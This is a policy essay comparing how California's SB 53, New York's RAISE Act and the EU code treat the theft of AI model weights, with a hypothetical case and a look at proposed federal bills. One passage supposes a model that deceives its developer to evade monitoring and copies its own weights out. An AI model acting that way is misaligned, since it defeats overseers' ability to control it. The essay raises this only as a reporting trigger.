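Governments held most of the evidence in both nuclear disputes, but with AI the developer usually holds it, so a government may learn of a theft only if the developer reports it. The main reporting rules are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Only the European code calls for a report if someone steals a model's weights and no injury is known.

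### Three rules on stolen weights

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of weights only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, words this condition identically.

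Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign the EU code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, the European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists theft of model weights as a reportable breach even if it causes no injury.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unauthorised access to weights, or changing or copying them, "that results in death or bodily injury" | The same | "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" |
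| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 5 days after the developer becomes aware |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Public? | No, apart from a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No, apart from a yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No duty to publish the report |

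Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that report goes to an appropriate authority such as the police.

New York's law was originally broader. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version the legislature first passed would have required developers to report theft of weights or unauthorised use of a model if it was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of a Mythos-class model would probably have met that test on the day the developer discovered it. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, is closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

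Two other clauses in the state laws could apply to a theft that injures nobody. One covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than a billion dollars of damage from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report at once that a model had tricked its monitors and copied itself out, but would not have to do so if a person stole the same file.

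The injury condition is also hard to apply because somebody has to establish that a stolen copy caused the injury, and investigators of real attacks often can't tell which model the attackers used. A developer could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report because nobody had traced the harm to its model.

### One theft under all three

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 someone copies the weights of a restricted cyber model. The developer operates in California and New York and has signed the EU code. It discovers the theft on 3 March, 30 days later, and knows of no harm.

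Neither state requires a report. The EU code calls for one by 8 March, 35 days after the theft. This first report must give the dates, the chain of events, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The developer then has to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It is unclear when a theft of weights counts as resolved, since the developer can't get the copy back.

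The EU duty to report weight theft is uncertain. The code names weight theft explicitly, but its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Theft is not on that list, so a developer could argue that a theft with no known harm is not a serious incident and need not be reported. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves unanswered.

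No rule sets a date by which the public would learn of this theft. If the developer found out on 20 August that criminals had used the stolen model in an attack on a hospital that injured a patient, it would have to report to New York by 23 August and to California by 4 September. The public might read about the incident in the states' yearly summaries from January 2028, eleven months after the theft. The summaries would not name the developer, and both states must leave out details that would compromise its security.

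All the deadlines run from discovery, so they don't affect how long a thief goes unnoticed. In this example, a one-day deadline would bring the EU report forward only from day 35 to day 31, while finding the theft a week after it happened would bring the report forward by more than three weeks.

California and New York also accept incident reports from members of the public, so a hobbyist who found the stolen weights on a file-sharing site could alert the state, though neither state has to review such a report. Both states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer could keep quiet about the theft, but would take a legal risk by publicly claiming that the weights were secure.

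None of the three rules clearly covers distillation, so the disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary. The rules also put the duty to report on the developer that loses a capability, so a developer that suddenly gains one doesn't have to explain where it came from.

### What Congress might change

A federal bill would close much of this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require developers to report stolen weights to the Commerce Department within seven days, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would also cover attempted thefts with a credible chance of success and near misses in which the developer escaped only by luck. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Moran called the bill an early-warning mechanism.

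In the invented case, the developer would have to report by 10 March. The Commerce Department would then have up to 30 days to inform congressional leaders and several committee chairs, or 48 hours if there was an ongoing risk of serious harm. The public would again have no right to see the report.

Two other proposals deal with weaknesses in AI systems rather than thefts. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would set up a voluntary programme and a national database for flaws in AI systems, according to the House Science Committee. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) includes "model theft or extraction attacks" in its definition of an AI security vulnerability. A record of such weaknesses might help developers prevent a theft, but it wouldn't show that one had happened.

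Congress could also weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the sponsor's summary named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill would override. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, outlined a revision that would leave stricter state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but nobody had published its full text by the end of the month. As of 2 December, there was still no comprehensive federal law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

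### What other observers can see

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, share indicators of distillation. This helps them detect activity that each company could miss on its own. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers deliberately spread their requests over several providers. For example, if four companies each see the same payment card on 60 accounts, but investigate only cards with more than 100, none of them will act unless they share data showing that the card is on 240 accounts in total.

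Sharing can't reveal purchased conversations or stolen weights that a thief runs in private, because neither leaves anything unusual in the members' records. The members are also competitors, so privacy and competition law may limit what they can exchange about customers.

Government testers such as CAISI and the UK's AISI can establish that a restricted capability has become public, sometimes within days of a model's release, but not how the developer obtained it. They also can't test a model that its holder keeps private. They could do more if closed developers gave them reference material in advance, such as a protected copy of their model weights for an ancestry test.

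Chip checks would monitor computing power instead of models. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips to carry a means of verifying their location before export. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* from the server has an upper limit:

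$$d\le\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is therefore at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China, as long as nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays can also cause one.

This could help settle some smuggling allegations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions claims that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. It also describes a push for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring also thought that Congress might restrict chip exports before its new members take their seats.

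A location check would not have helped much with the chips that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand, because it would have confirmed where the chips were but not who was renting them. To learn that, a government needs cloud companies to identify their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such a rule might reveal a customer's name and the size of a training run, unless the customer used a front company. It would not reveal whether the training data included Claude's answers, and it would not apply to a foreign cloud company outside American control.

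The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but each government learns through it only what the other chooses to share. The channel might be useful if criminals obtained a dangerous model, since both governments would want to contain the damage. But if the United States suspected a Chinese developer of stealing one, using the channel would reveal to the Chinese government how much American investigators knew.

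### Three objections to disclosure

A public notice of a theft would tell the thief that the developer had noticed, and an explanation of how the thief got in could help others do the same. These are good reasons not to publish everything at once, and all three rules already keep the reports confidential. The EU code also lets developers submit the root-cause analysis later. But confidentiality means that other developers with the same weakness won't hear about it unless the government or the victim warns them. Whoever receives the reports also becomes a target, since their files would describe how thieves had broken into the leading AI companies.

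Developers also have commercial reasons to accuse rivals or to stay silent. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a laboratory that found a security vulnerability would tell the world, notify the government in confidence or quietly fix it. The cases so far suggest that developers are more willing to disclose incidents that make a rival look bad than ones that embarrass themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered detailed accounts of rivals distilling their models, while Meta and Mistral commented on their leaked weights only after strangers had posted them.

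Moran's bill tries to make developers more willing to report honestly. Nobody could use a developer's report against it in court, and governments could not use the report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except for violations of the reporting rules themselves. Investigators could still rely on evidence they obtained independently. The bill would also impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so hiding a theft for 30 days could cost $60 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that puts a company in the law's "large" category. A company that feared losing customers might well risk that fine to hide a theft.

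These measures do not address exaggerated accusations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's figures, including 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 that the company attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators. SCSP labels all of these figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. An accuser could address this by letting a neutral laboratory inspect a random sample of the records, with customers' names removed.

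Outsiders can't check intelligence claims either. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the White House's accusation in firmer terms, writing that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. The passage doesn't include the number of requests or any sample prompts, so it adds the agencies' authority to the claim but little that anyone else can test. Benchmarks can't supply the missing evidence. SCSP gives K3 an ECI score of 158, near the top of scaling01's estimated range and three to five points above the rough projection from earlier Chinese models. That makes K3 look more like a jump than the earlier estimate did, but SCSP cautions that the score doesn't show the cause.

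Governments that can't publish the evidence without exposing its source can still let people outside the agencies review it in secret, as a panel did in 1999 with the assessment of Chinese nuclear espionage. Mandatory reports would also help. Under Moran's bill, the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees would learn of each developer's report and could compare it with the agencies' public claims.

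### After a confirmed leak

None of these laws, bills or codes sets out a specific response to a confirmed theft of weights. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they respond to critical safety incidents. But a theft that causes no injury doesn't count as such an incident, so a framework could comply with the law without including a plan for that kind of theft. Moran's bill would let the government use a report to reduce a risk to national security or public safety, but it doesn't specify how.

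The EU code comes closest. A serious incident can oblige a developer to reassess its model. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and, as necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These steps suit problems with a model running in its developer's own service, but they do little if the model is stolen, because the thief keeps a working copy when customers lose access. If the stolen model is a cyber model, withdrawing it could even make matters worse, because defenders could no longer use it.

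The code exempts a model from the security commitments if a more capable one is available for download, and it does not require the download to be authorised. Taken literally, this means that if a thief published one developer's weights, signatories would no longer be committed to protecting the weights of any model less capable than the stolen one.

A more useful plan would depend on what had leaked. If a cyber model were stolen, the developer could give more defenders access to the original so that they could find and fix the flaws the thief was likely to find. It could also tell the makers of vulnerable software which kinds of attack to expect, and give government testers what they need to recognise a copy. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already gives defenders this kind of access on a limited scale. The developer would still have to decide in advance how far to widen access, and how sure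 of the theft it needed to be first.
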